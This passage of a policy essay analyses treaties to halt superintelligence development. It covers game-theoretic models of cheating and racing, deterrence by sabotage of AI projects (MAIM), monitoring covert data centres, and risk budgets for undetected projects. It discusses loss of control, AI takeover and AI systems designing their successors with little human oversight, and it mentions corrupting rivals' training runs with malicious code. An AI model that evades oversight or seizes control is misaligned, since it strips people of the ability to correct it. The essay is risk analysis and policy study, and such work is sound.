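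Another commenter answered that "the game theory doesn't work out this way." In a model with two countries, each can gain power over the other by building an AI more capable than the level that would be best for both. If governments think AI is very dangerous, they will agree on a lower limit and then have the same reason to exceed it. Someone objected that countries sometimes keep their promises out of honour, even when breaking them would benefit them. The reply was that honour is a separate reason from fear, which determines where the limit should be but not whether countries keep to the treaty. That depends on honour and transparency.

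The critic's point is easier to see with numbers. Let success be worth 1 and a catastrophe cost 9, as before, and let a rival's success cost 1. If both countries build, each has an even chance of finishing first, and the first to finish either causes a catastrophe or wins. If both keep the agreement, each scores zero. These are one government's expected scores:

| | Rival complies | Rival cheats |
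|---|---|---|
| **p = 5 per cent** | | |
| Government complies | 0 | −1.4 |
| Government cheats | +0.5 | −0.45 |
| **p = 15 per cent** | | |
| Government complies | 0 | −2.2 |
| Government cheats | −0.5 | −1.35 |

A government that puts p at 5 per cent would rather sign than race, because it would lose 0.45 in an open race. But once its rival has also signed, it can gain 0.5 by cheating. A government that puts p at 15 per cent would also sign, but it would not want to cheat as long as it trusted its rival. The reader's argument therefore works for governments that put p above 10 per cent, but signing does not show that a government is one of them.

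The critic's other claim, that more fear merely lowers the limit, holds if the risk rises gradually with capability. Suppose each new level of capability brings a country ordinary benefits worth 10, while the expected loss from accidents is 1 for the first level, 2 for the second and so on. The two countries should stop at level 10, because the expected loss from level 11 would exceed its benefits. A country that continues in secret also gains power worth 5 at each level, so it goes on to level 15. If both governments come to believe that the danger is five times as great, the agreed limit falls to level 2 and the cheater stops at level 3.

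The government is still tempted to violate the treaty, as the critic said, but by one level instead of five. It would not be tempted at all if it believed that the expected loss from the first forbidden level exceeded 15. Governments are unlikely to believe this while nobody knows where the danger threshold lies.

Another commenter described a harder case, in which researchers find a very efficient way to build superintelligence and both governments know about it. Each could then run such a system without the other's knowledge, so both would have to refuse, knowing that the other might not. The commenter did not think this impossible, but called it "a significantly higher bar" than the fear needed to make the deal work until then. Plan A's designers don't count on governments to refuse. According to Astral Codex Ten, they wanted a deal that would benefit each side even if it expected the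 other to try as hard as it could to cheat.

### What suspicion does to the decision

In the table, the government that puts p at 15 per cent builds if it believes its rival is cheating, because complying would then score −2.2 and building −1.35. If it puts the chance of cheating at q, complying scores −2.2q and building scores −0.5(1 − q) − 1.35q. The two are equal when q is about 37 per cent, so the government keeps the agreement if q is lower than that. A government that fears AI more can tolerate more doubt about its rival. If it put p at 30 per cent, it would keep the agreement until q reached 74 per cent. At 5 per cent, it would cheat however much it trusted its rival.

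Suspicion has a stronger effect if leaders think defeat is as bad as extinction. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) imagine an American government about to develop superintelligence. It thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of losing control of the system, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America does not. It regards Chinese dominance and a Chinese loss of control as equally bad. A government that cares above all about its own survival will build, because 10 per cent is less than 20. In the earlier formula, with L still nine times V, the highest p it would accept rises from 10 to 28 per cent.

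These examples assume, like Gan's main scenario, that whoever finishes first ends the other's project. If the rival continues anyway, a second project only adds to the risk of an accident. It might still protect the government from defeat, but a leader could not honestly defend it as protection from the rival's mistakes.

### When racing defeats its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman do not think the American government in their example should race. When they wrote, some people were urging the United States to set up a crash programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Katzke and Futerman accepted two of these advocates' assumptions for the sake of argument. One is that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, even over rivals with nuclear weapons. The other is that states are well informed, rational and mainly concerned with surviving.

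They argue that, on those assumptions, a racing country faces three dangers in turn. Its rivals may attack the project before it is finished. If they do not, the country may lose control of the system. If it keeps control, the few people in charge of the AI will have the same decisive advantage over their fellow citizens, and could end the democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

Katzke and Futerman argue that if an AI would give its owner a decisive advantage, losing control of it would be both worse and more likely, though they take no position on how likely. A system able to overpower every army in the world could overpower its owner's. For its owner to gain a lead that no other country could match, the AI would also have to improve extremely fast, which would give its developers little time to adapt their methods of control. Gains large enough to justify a race therefore tend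 to bring larger losses and a higher risk, whereas the simple formula treats V, L and p as independent.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. This is also called a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit each alone. An essay in Fortune (2026) used the same comparison for the whole AI competition between the United States and China. In Katzke and Futerman's illustrative scores, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country and a race is worth 1. A country that cheats alone gets 2 and the other gets 0, assuming their table is meant to be read in the order that matches their description.

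With those scores, a country should show restraint if it thinks the chance that the other will do the same is greater than one in nine. Katzke and Futerman conclude more generally that verification could be "far from perfect" and still sustain an agreement. It might be needed mainly at the start, until each side had seen the other keep its word.

This conclusion depends heavily on the score of 2 for cheating alone. If a government thought successful cheating was worth 11, it would cheat whatever it believed about its rival. The argument for a low score is good when the government is seeking world domination. It is weaker when the government exceeds a treaty limit to get better cyberweapons or faster growth, which may look like a modest gain at a modest risk. Such a project could still cross the danger threshold by accident.

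The third danger, that an AI could concentrate power in a few hands, would not deter everyone either, because an autocrat may welcome it. One reader of *AI 2040* complained that it equated China's interests with those of Xi Jinping and his circle. The reader's point was that these leaders would make the decision, and they might lose power under a treaty that made ordinary citizens richer. The reply was that losing the race to the United States would put them in even more danger.

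In a newer model, whether a government would take the risk depends heavily on who is ahead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that can each race, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, or pause to make the technology safe. It expresses the harm from a catastrophe, C, as a multiple of the value of winning. Two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but the formulas allow for either racing or pausing.

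In this model, if the winner takes everything and the outcome is fairly predictable, two evenly matched countries both race when C is below about 1.6. When C is above about 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. Between those values, each pauses only if it trusts the other to pause. A country that trusts its rival to pause will therefore do so at a much lower C than the simple formula suggests. Under that formula, V ÷ (V + L), a government facing a 15 per cent risk would build unless L were at least 5.7 times V. The thresholds differ because a country that pauses in the model can still win safely later. A treaty that promised its members an eventual share in safe AI would similarly reduce what they give up by pausing.

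Now suppose one country has a 90 per cent chance of winning when both make the same choice. It will pause on its own once C exceeds about 1, because it has little need to hurry. The country behind will not join the pause until C reaches about 3.7. If both put C at 3, the leader pauses and the other country races to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "subversion". It fits the most likely kind of covert project fairly well, because a losing government has the most to gain from cheating, even if it fears AI as much as everyone else.

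### Knowing how close the rival is

Once a race has begun, governments also have to weigh their fear of an accident against their fear of losing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models this as a competition between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e measures the enmity between teams.

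If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, each of n teams expects to win with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more than watching a rival win. The cut also adds ε/n to the chance that the team causes a disaster. The expected gain equals the expected loss when s = μ ÷ (en), so safety falls as enmity or the number of teams rises. If μ is at least en, teams take full precautions, because skill then matters so much that cutting safety gains them little.

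Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know only their own skill and for teams that know everyone's. With μ set at 2, they give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody's skill known | Own skill known | Everyone's skill known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
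| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Knowledge about skill makes the race more dangerous because teams can see when cutting corners will help them win. A team with a long lead has room to be careful, but one that sees a rival close behind takes more risk to stay in front. In the model, though, when skill matters little and enmity is low, the race is safer if teams know everyone's skill than if each knows only its own.

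This is awkward for arms control, since inspectors exist to tell each side what the other is doing. But every team in the model is always building, so none can discover that its rivals have stopped. Monitoring that shows a rival is complying removes the reason to race, though monitoring is dangerous if it reveals secret progress that nobody can stop. At full enmity, the model also treats a disaster as no worse than a rival's victory, so it can't represent a government too frightened to build at all. Roussel and colleagues changed that assumption, which is one reason they found more room for a pause.

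### The least worried government

When more than two countries could build a dangerous AI, restraint depends on the country least worried about the danger. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which every member wants only the common good and any member can take a step that affects them all. If each acts on its own judgement, the group will take the step more often than it should, because it takes only one member who overrates the step. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, relates this to auctions, where the winner often pays too much because the winner is whoever valued the item most highly.

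Suppose ten governments could each build a dangerous AI and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging the risk acceptable. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one makes the mistake is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent. With two such governments, it is 19 per cent. Real governments would read much of the same research and share some of its errors. If all ten relied on one assessment, the chance of at least one government making the mistake would be 10 per cent, but all ten would make it.

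*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the unilateralist's curse is weaker for governments that know they can be wrong. Suppose the risk is as likely to be acceptable as not, and three governments independently judge it, each with a 90 per cent chance of being right. If one finds the risk acceptable and the other two do not, there is a 90 per cent chance that the one is wrong. A sensible leader in that position would hold back. In practice, though, the leader's own scientists may claim to have solved a safety problem that no one else has, and outsiders cannot be asked to check because the project is secret.

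Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which agents would be reluctant to act when their peers would not. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that even they concede the historical record does not support it. That is a reasonable objection to applying the principle to every new idea, but it is weaker where one mistake could be permanent, because if such a mistake had already happened, we would not be here to study the record.

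### When self-restraint can carry weight

Self-restraint depends on governments holding similar beliefs about the danger. The expert estimates described earlier were consistent with a p anywhere from below 1 per cent to about 40 per cent. If L is nine times V, a government that trusted the lowest estimates would cheat and one that trusted the highest would not, though both might sign the same treaty.

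Roussel and colleagues think concern is growing, and point to open letters from scientists, opinion polls and the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, see less sign of it in Washington, where President Trump has said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They do not think China is yet bent on racing to superintelligence. Today's speeches are not quite a fair test of the LessWrong reader's claim, which was about governments already frightened into a drastic agreement. But that fear might fade under a new leader or after ten years without an accident, bringing a government's estimate of p back below its limit.

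It also helps if few governments are able to build a dangerous system. Only a handful of states now have the chips and the people to do so, but better methods would let smaller projects build one too. On the assumptions above, the chance that at least one government misjudges the risk is 19 per cent with two capable governments and 65 per cent with ten. Self-restraint is therefore likely to be most dependable in the early years of an agreement.

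Finally, the people who could stop a project have to hear about its dangers. Roussel and colleagues admit that they treat each country as a single rational player, although real decisions come from officials with their own ambitions and elections to win. The head of a secret laboratory may end their own career by reporting that the system cannot be made safe, and a president who never gets the report won't know about the danger. Governments could reduce this problem by giving both sides' leaders the same evidence before they sign a treaty, and by letting a project's engineers report directly to someone outside it.

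Even where fear of an accident deters governments, it deters the most cautious ones first. Suppose it cuts the chance of a covert project from 40 to 10 per cent. If the chance that such a project causes a catastrophe stays at 5 per cent, the overall risk falls from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent. If the governments that still go ahead are the careless ones, whose projects have a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the overall risk falls only to 1.5 per cent.

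## Can threats against covert projects make violations tolerable again?

Governments that do not fear their own AI enough to hold back might still fear how other countries would respond. Several writers propose threatening states for building dangerous AI, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for using a weapon. If such threats prevented most secret projects and stopped the rest early, the parties to an agreement might again be able to accept imperfect monitoring.

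### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, wrote in *TIME* that countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". The most widely discussed version of the idea came two years later in *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after Mutual Assured Destruction, the Cold War situation in which each superpower could still destroy the other after being attacked.

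*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) starts from rivals' fear that a state with the only superintelligence could disarm everyone else, whatever it had promised. Rivals also have the means to interfere. The paper points out that leading AI projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most AI companies is poor, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

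Rivals would begin with spying and covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run. If that failed, they could escalate to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and finally to attacks on targets unrelated to AI. A government that expected this response would see little point in rushing to build superintelligence and might prefer to negotiate.

The main trigger for an attack under MAIM is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without people. Hendrycks and Khoja regard this as a likely route to loss of control as well as to dominance, because AI systems would be designing their successors with very little human oversight. Even allies of the country running the project would have reason to worry. A rival would not need to know whether the project's leaders were seeking dominance or were just careless, because it would be attacking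 the activity behind both dangers. In this respect, MAIM addresses the accident problem in a way that a second-strike force cannot.

Whether states would behave like this is uncertain. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney considers a case in which the United States is ahead and China tries to stop it. Delaney gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60 per cent chance that, if so, China would attack hard enough to delay the American programme by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that Washington would then back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three happening is about 25 per cent. That estimate is for a race that China can watch, and would presumably be lower if China first had to find the project.

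### Denial and punishment

A rival can try to deter an AI project by threatening to sabotage it (deterrence by denial) or by threatening unrelated targets (deterrence by punishment). Denial is usually less likely to start a wider war, but on its own it gives a government only a weak reason not to attempt the project. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, observed that a country loses about as much by halting its own programme as by having a rival destroy it.

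In the earlier example, a government that puts p at 5 per cent gained 0.5 on average by cheating while its rival complied. If the rival has an even chance of destroying the project before it finishes, the average gain falls to 0.25, so the government is still better off cheating. Cheating leaves it worse off on average only if it loses more than 0.5 from getting caught, on top of losing the project. Wasted money and sanctions would both count towards that loss.

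Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats can help even if they do not stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money protecting its data centres, and its refusal to back down would reveal its intentions. It might also choose safer methods if other countries reserved their harshest threats for the most dangerous ones. That last effect would help prevent accidents, but only if outsiders could tell which methods a project was using.

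Sabotage may also do less damage than its planners hope. David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), notes that developers can restore a corrupted training run from an earlier copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In war games that Abecassis had seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both projects continued, but more slowly.

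Even a very destructive attack might not delay a country for long in an open race. Suppose a country's stock of chips doubles every year, and an attack destroys 90 per cent of the stock but does not affect the supply of new chips. New chips would make up the loss in about 11 months. If a treaty kept a covert project from buying new chips, the project would take far longer to recover, so sabotage should work better alongside an agreement than without one.

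MIRI's proposals combine the two in this way. Under the draft treaty of Scher and colleagues, governments would control the supply of chips from the start. If anyone appeared to be moving towards superintelligence, they would first apply diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions. According to a separate MIRI post, they would then use cyber operations against the project, and after that seize or disable its hardware, destroying it only in extreme cases. A country that left the treaty would have 12 months to help neutralise its large chip clusters, and would face the same measures if it then raced for superintelligence.

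In the MIRI post on covert projects, Aaron Scher expected leaders who believed in the danger to go further and tell other countries to accept monitoring or have their AI infrastructure destroyed, even at the risk of a military response. Scher called this "verification at gunpoint".

### Mutually Assured Compute Destruction

The AI Futures Project's Plan A needs a much faster response, because it lets the world's stock of chips keep growing while holding back progress in methods. In Forethought's critique, Tom Davidson calculates that computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. An intelligence explosion that would have taken a year at the start of the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and a day or less in 2040, according to the modellers' rule of thumb for how computing power speeds up such an explosion.

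Plan A proposes Mutually Assured Compute Destruction. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular encrypted "continue" messages from the other country to keep running. A government that detected a violation would stop sending the messages and destroy the other side's data centres. Daniel Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the aim was to return to roughly the situation before the deal, so that a renewed race would not start with all the computing power built in the meantime.

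This is strong denial against a government that secretly misuses a declared data centre. It works much less well against a hidden one, which would be nowhere near Mongolia or Canada and would not need anyone's messages. The other side could punish the sponsor by destroying its lawful data centres, but the covert project would carry on with a larger share of the remaining computing power.

Davidson doubts that a government would carry out the threat. Fear of retaliation discourages attacks under nuclear deterrence, but here it would discourage the victim of a violation from enforcing the deal, because the violator could destroy the victim's data centres in return. To prevent quick rebuilding, both sides would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. A president unsure about the danger might deliberate for several days, and an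 intelligence explosion could be over by then.

A small violation makes this problem worse. Few leaders would wreck the world economy over a suspicious building that might contain 10,000 chips, and a cheater could count on that. The Soviet leadership made a similar bet at Krasnoyarsk, expecting Washington to treat the radar as a technicality. A threat to raid the building would be more believable, but only if its location were known.

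Davidson suggests having highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval if they detect a violation. That would make the threat more credible, but it would also create a new risk, an attack triggered by a false alarm. The nuclear false alarms of 1979 and 1983 ended safely because officers doubted the warnings, and this scheme would remove the people who could question a warning.

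### Drawing a line before the danger threshold

Abecassis draws on earlier work on deterrence to set out seven conditions for a threat to work. The first three concern the red line, the act that triggers the response. Nobody should be able to reach the forbidden goal without crossing it, the threatening side must be able to monitor it, and both sides must understand where it is. The threatening side also needs the ability and the will to act. The expected penalty has to outweigh the gain, and the other government has to respond to what it stands to gain or lose.

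Abecassis thinks MAIM fails mainly because of its red line, an intelligence recursion. A recursion comes so late that rivals might have too little time to react. A government could also approach it gradually, by letting AI do slightly more of the research each month, without taking any step that seemed worth a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, by most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence. If that time proved too short, inspections would let states agree on earlier red lines. They also argue that a red line can deter without being precise. American generals have suggested that a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how devastating the attack would have to be.

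That is a good answer when the harm is deliberate, because a cautious government can stay well away from a vague line. With accidents, two governments could agree on a clear line and still set it above the danger threshold, since nobody knows where that threshold is. A project could then cause a catastrophe before doing anything to trigger the threat.

The response also has to come before the project crosses the threshold. Scher and colleagues want to stop dangerous systems from being trained because, once one exists, authorities have to control everyone who might run it as well as everyone who might train another. Davidson describes a cheater who keeps copying the model and the methods behind it elsewhere. An attack on the original data centre would then destroy the chips but leave the dangerous system intact.

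Gradual escalation is awkward for the same reason. It gives a government time to back down, but a project past the threshold remains dangerous while diplomats wait for sanctions to work. If the risk of an accident were 1 per cent a month, the risk over six months of sanctions would be about 6 per cent.

Abecassis proposes moving the red line earlier, to the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Both are easier to monitor than research, and a violation at that stage would probably leave more time to respond. But a threshold high enough to be easy to monitor may miss small projects. The draft treaty would ban groups of chips totalling more than 16 H100e outside monitored facilities, which covers almost any covert project worth worrying about. Finding every such group would be extremely hard, as the earlier estimates of leftover chips suggest.

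### The observability objection

A threat to destroy a covert AI project deters only sponsors who think somebody will find the project in time. The threat of nuclear retaliation did not depend on finding hidden missiles, because a nuclear attack would be obvious.

Some of the first objections to MAIM concerned other differences from nuclear deterrence. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, argues that retaliation would be less reliable and attacks would be harder to attribute. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that neither point matters much because MAIM relies on pre-emption instead of retaliation. A government can fear sabotage without knowing who would be responsible. This seems right, but pre-emption requires early detection.

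In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that governments could see enough of their rivals' AI progress. Spies and satellites can count chips and data centres, but progress also depends on better algorithms and more efficient use of data, which are much harder to observe. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, having used far less infrastructure than its American competitors, senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised.

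Arnold adds that progress may come in sudden bursts and in many laboratories at once. Governments would have to rely partly on espionage, and the target could not easily tell whether foreign spies wanted to monitor its research or steal it. The target might also spread false information to make its programme look less advanced.

False alarms and missed threats could both be dangerous. In one of Arnold's examples, the United States sees China stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service, mistakes this for a race to superintelligence and attacks. In another, American intelligence misses an important new design and the United States does nothing. Each side would also know that the other might attack by mistake, giving both a reason to attack first.

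*Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because states would need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. They could avoid this circularity by threatening assets unrelated to dangerous AI until the other country let inspectors in. Abecassis considers such a threat close to blackmail and apparently unprecedented, though Scher's ultimatum resembles it.

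Hendrycks and Khoja think states will accept inspections only if they have a strong reason to, and that the prospect of sabotage would provide one. This may be the best argument for making threats. Two governments that each fear being attacked by mistake have good reason to show each other what they are doing. But much of the protection then comes from the inspections. Delaney, who is fairly sympathetic to MAIM's logic, also thinks that whether a stand-off lasts or someone attempts a secret breakout "depends crucially on verification".

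The defenders also say that poor visibility is a problem for any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. That is fair if the alternative is an open race. But once an agreement has stopped that race, hidden projects are a much larger share of the danger, and they lack the features that make frontier projects easy targets. Ten thousand H100s would cost about $400 million rather than the billions needed for a frontier project, and a government could disguise a site of that size far more easily than one of today's largest data centres.

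### How threats change the projects that remain

A government that takes the threat of attack seriously has reasons to hide its project, spread it over several sites and finish quickly. Delaney mentions underground data centres and training spread over many locations as ways for a country to keep going under attack. Dispersal might help by slowing the work. But a government that expected an attack would also tell fewer people, skip slow tests and keep spare copies of the model elsewhere, all of which make an accident more likely or harder to contain.

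Some of the advice for making MAIM stable could have similar side effects. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation. Delaney notes that people who favour MAIM might also want data centres to have less than the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could watch and sabotage them without using missiles. Weaker security would also make it easier for a covert project to steal a model.

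Sabotage could even cause an accident. Delaney suggests that China might insert malicious code into American training runs, or claim to have done so, to stop the United States from trusting its own models. If the Americans failed to notice real tampering, they would be running a powerful system altered by a foreign intelligence service, perhaps with effects that neither country intended.

Threats give a sponsor another reason to conceal an accident. The Soviet government lied about Sverdlovsk for 13 years when telling the truth would mainly have meant admitting a treaty violation. A government that expected a missile strike in response would have an even stronger motive to stay silent. An agreement could promise leniency to anyone who immediately reported a loss of control, but a leader who had just been caught cheating might not trust the promise.

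These effects reduce the benefit of threats but may not cancel it. If a threat prevents two-thirds of covert projects, it lowers the expected number of accidents unless it more than triples the risk from each remaining project. An increase that large seems unlikely if the threat is mainly to the project itself, though no one has evidence either way.

### Countries and groups outside the agreement

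MIRI would apply its enforcement measures to countries that never joined the agreement. It would also offer them reasons to join, such as access to the members' computing clusters. Countries that stayed out would be denied advanced chips, and members would ban imports of their AI services. MIRI recognises that a state might still race to build superintelligence if it thought it could finish before anyone stopped it. Members who doubted that they could stop that state might then abandon the agreement and race too.

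MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world deals with governments that seek forbidden technology. North Korea is not a very encouraging example, since it left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, endured severe sanctions and built nuclear weapons anyway. Other states have tolerated this partly because they can threaten to retaliate if North Korea uses the weapons. They could not fall back on that threat if a similar government finished building an AI that it could not control. Iran, whose nuclear programme other states have repeatedly sabotaged, is closer to what MAIM's supporters have in mind.

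Threats of punishment work less well against criminal or terrorist groups, which have no lawful data centres to lose and may already be hiding from the police. In the exchange about drug cartels, MIRI relied mostly on denying such groups chips and researchers. It expected governments to crack down on chip smuggling and discourage researchers from joining, much as they try to prevent terrorist recruitment. A company running a secret project inside a member state is easier to deal with, because its government can arrest the managers and seize the chips without risking a war.

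### The project that nobody finds

Suppose that without threats, ten governments would each start a covert project with an independent 5 per cent risk of catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 40 per cent. If threats dissuade eight of them, and other governments find and stop one of the two remaining projects in time, the chance falls to 5 per cent.

That would be an enormous improvement and is a good reason to include penalties in an agreement. But the last remaining project is still as dangerous as it would have been without penalties, or more dangerous if its leaders are hurrying to avoid an attack. Governments that rely on threats of sabotage therefore have to keep looking for that project.

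## How much detection would be enough?

No monitoring system is certain to find every covert project, so governments would have to decide how many they could accept missing. They could tolerate missing most projects that stay far below the danger threshold, but each missed project that is able to cross it adds to the chance of a catastrophe.

### A budget for the remaining risk

Even an agreement that works as designed leaves some residual risk. Over a decade, the part that comes from covert projects is roughly

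residual risk = q × u × p

where q is the probability that someone starts a dangerous covert project during the decade, u is the probability that nobody stops it before it crosses the danger threshold, and p, as before, is the probability that it then causes a catastrophe. The formula allows for only one project. If several were likely, q would become the expected number of projects, and the result would slightly overstate the risk.

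Suppose q is 0.3 and p is 0.2, which are illustrative values, like the others in this calculation. If monitors caught nobody, the risk would be 0.3 × 0.2, or 6 per cent per decade. A government that would accept a 1 per cent risk needs u to be at most 0.01 ÷ 0.06, or about 17 per cent, which means missing no more than one dangerous project in six. For a 0.1 per cent risk, the limit on u is 1.7 per cent, or one project in 60. For Arthur Compton's reported limit of three in a million, it is one project in 20,000.

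Unlike a few hidden missiles, undetected AI projects would not be harmless. A government would accept them only because it expected them to be rare.

How rare missed projects have to be depends heavily on p, and therefore on how hard someone thinks it is to make an AI system pursue the goals its developers intended. The expert estimates discussed earlier left p anywhere from below 1 per cent to about 40 per cent. If p is 1 per cent, the risk is only 0.3 per cent even when monitors catch nobody, so the 1 per cent limit requires no monitoring. If p is 40 per cent, monitors have to stop eleven dangerous projects out of twelve. Two officials could therefore agree on the chance of missing a project and still disagree about whether the treaty was adequately verifiable.

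Estimates of q are not much better than estimates of p. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A thought China would gain from signing and cheating even if its secret project failed, because the agreement would slow the Americans down. But that is more a reason to sign in bad faith than to pay for the project. *Additional research for Plan A*, by the team behind *AI 2040*, acknowledges that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and were still very uncertain.

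Better monitoring would also lower q, since governments that expect to get caught are less likely to start. In Gan's example, a one-in-three chance of getting caught was enough to deter cheating, but the budget above requires monitors to stop five projects in six. The extra detection is needed to stop governments that miscalculate or are desperate enough to try anyway.

### Finding a project in time

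Monitors have to find a project early enough for someone to stop it. Let T be the number of months from the start of the project until it crosses the danger threshold, and R the response time, meaning the months between detecting the project and stopping it. Monitors then have T − R months to find it. If their chances are the same every month,

u = exp(−h(T − R))

where h is the detection rate per month and exp is the exponential function. This is a smooth version of multiplying together the project's chances of escaping notice in each month.

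If a project needs 24 months and the response takes six, monitors have 18 months to detect it. For u to be one in six, h has to be ln 6 ÷ 18, or about 0.0995, which is equivalent to a 9.5 per cent chance of detection each month. For a ten-year project, monitors have 114 months, so a monthly chance of 1.6 per cent is enough. The table repeats the calculation for other values of p, keeping q at 0.3, the response time at six months and the acceptable risk at 1 per cent.

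| p | Share of dangerous projects that monitors may miss | Monthly chance of detection needed, 24-month project | Monthly chance of detection needed, ten-year project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | All | None | None |
| 5% | 67% | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 33% | 5.9% | 1.0% |
| 20% | 17% | 9.5% | 1.6% |
| 40% | 8% | 13% | 2.2% |
| 90% | 4% | 17% | 2.8% |

The required monthly chance of detection rises slowly as the acceptable risk falls, because the project has to stay hidden every month. With p at 20 per cent, cutting the acceptable risk from 1 to 0.1 per cent raises the required chance for a 24-month project only from 9.5 to 20 per cent. Even meeting Compton's limit would require only 42 per cent.

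That is probably too optimistic, because the formula treats each month as an independent chance. Suppose one dangerous project in ten is hidden so well that monitors would never find it. Then u cannot fall below 10 per cent, and the residual risk cannot fall below 0.6 per cent, however closely they watch for the others. Monitors could still meet the 1 per cent limit by raising their monthly chance of finding each of the others to 13.5 per cent, but they could not meet the 0.1 per cent limit. A government with a strict limit therefore gains more from finding ways to detect the hidden projects than from searching harder where it already looks.

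The slower the response, the higher the chance of detection has to be. If stopping a 24-month project takes a year instead of six months, the required monthly chance of detection rises from 9.5 to 14 per cent, and if it takes 18 months, to 26 per cent. If the response takes as long as the project itself, even immediate detection comes too late. Six years passed between the discovery of the Krasnoyarsk radar and the Soviet promise to dismantle it, three times the length of this project.

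T is uncertain too. The earlier estimates of what hidden chips could do suggest anything from months to more than a decade. T depends partly on the cheater, who can use more chips to finish sooner or fewer chips to lower the risk of discovery, and monitors would need a high enough detection rate for each of these choices. T will also shrink as AI methods improve. If a project that takes ten years when governments sign the treaty takes only two by the time they renew it, the monthly chance of detection has to be about six times as high.

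### Compared with no agreement

A government deciding whether to sign has to compare the residual risk with the risk of not signing. President Kennedy made this comparison in 1963 when defending a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. He conceded that a country might secretly violate it, but thought this risk far smaller than the risk of unlimited testing.

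For AI, suppose an open race carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe over a decade. Suppose also that an agreement has an even chance of lasting that long, which is about what the AI Futures Project's modellers gave Plan A. If the residual risk is 1 per cent when the agreement lasts and the full 20 per cent when it fails, the total risk is half of 1 plus half of 20, or 10.5 per cent. Signing would roughly halve the risk, even though some covert projects would go undetected.

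On the same assumptions, an agreement whose monitors caught nobody would have a total risk of 13 per cent. That still looks better than racing, but it assumes that q stays at 0.3. If the lack of monitoring made a covert project certain, the total would rise to 20 per cent and the agreement would achieve nothing. Much of the value of monitoring therefore comes from deterring covert projects.

The example also suggests that extra effort would do most good in making the agreement last. Reducing the residual risk from 1 to 0.1 per cent lowers the total risk only from 10.5 to about 10 per cent, whereas raising the agreement's chance of lasting the decade from 50 to 80 per cent lowers it to 4.8 per cent. Demanding stricter verification could easily leave everyone worse off if it made the treaty more likely to collapse.

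Some people put the danger of the alternative much higher. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimates a 7 per cent risk of AI takeover if strong international cooperation gives developers about ten years for safety work, and 75 per cent if hardly anyone makes an effort. If the gap is that wide, a 1 per cent risk from covert projects would not be a good reason to refuse an agreement. But if companies took considerable care even without a treaty, the risk would presumably be somewhere between 7 and 75 per cent.

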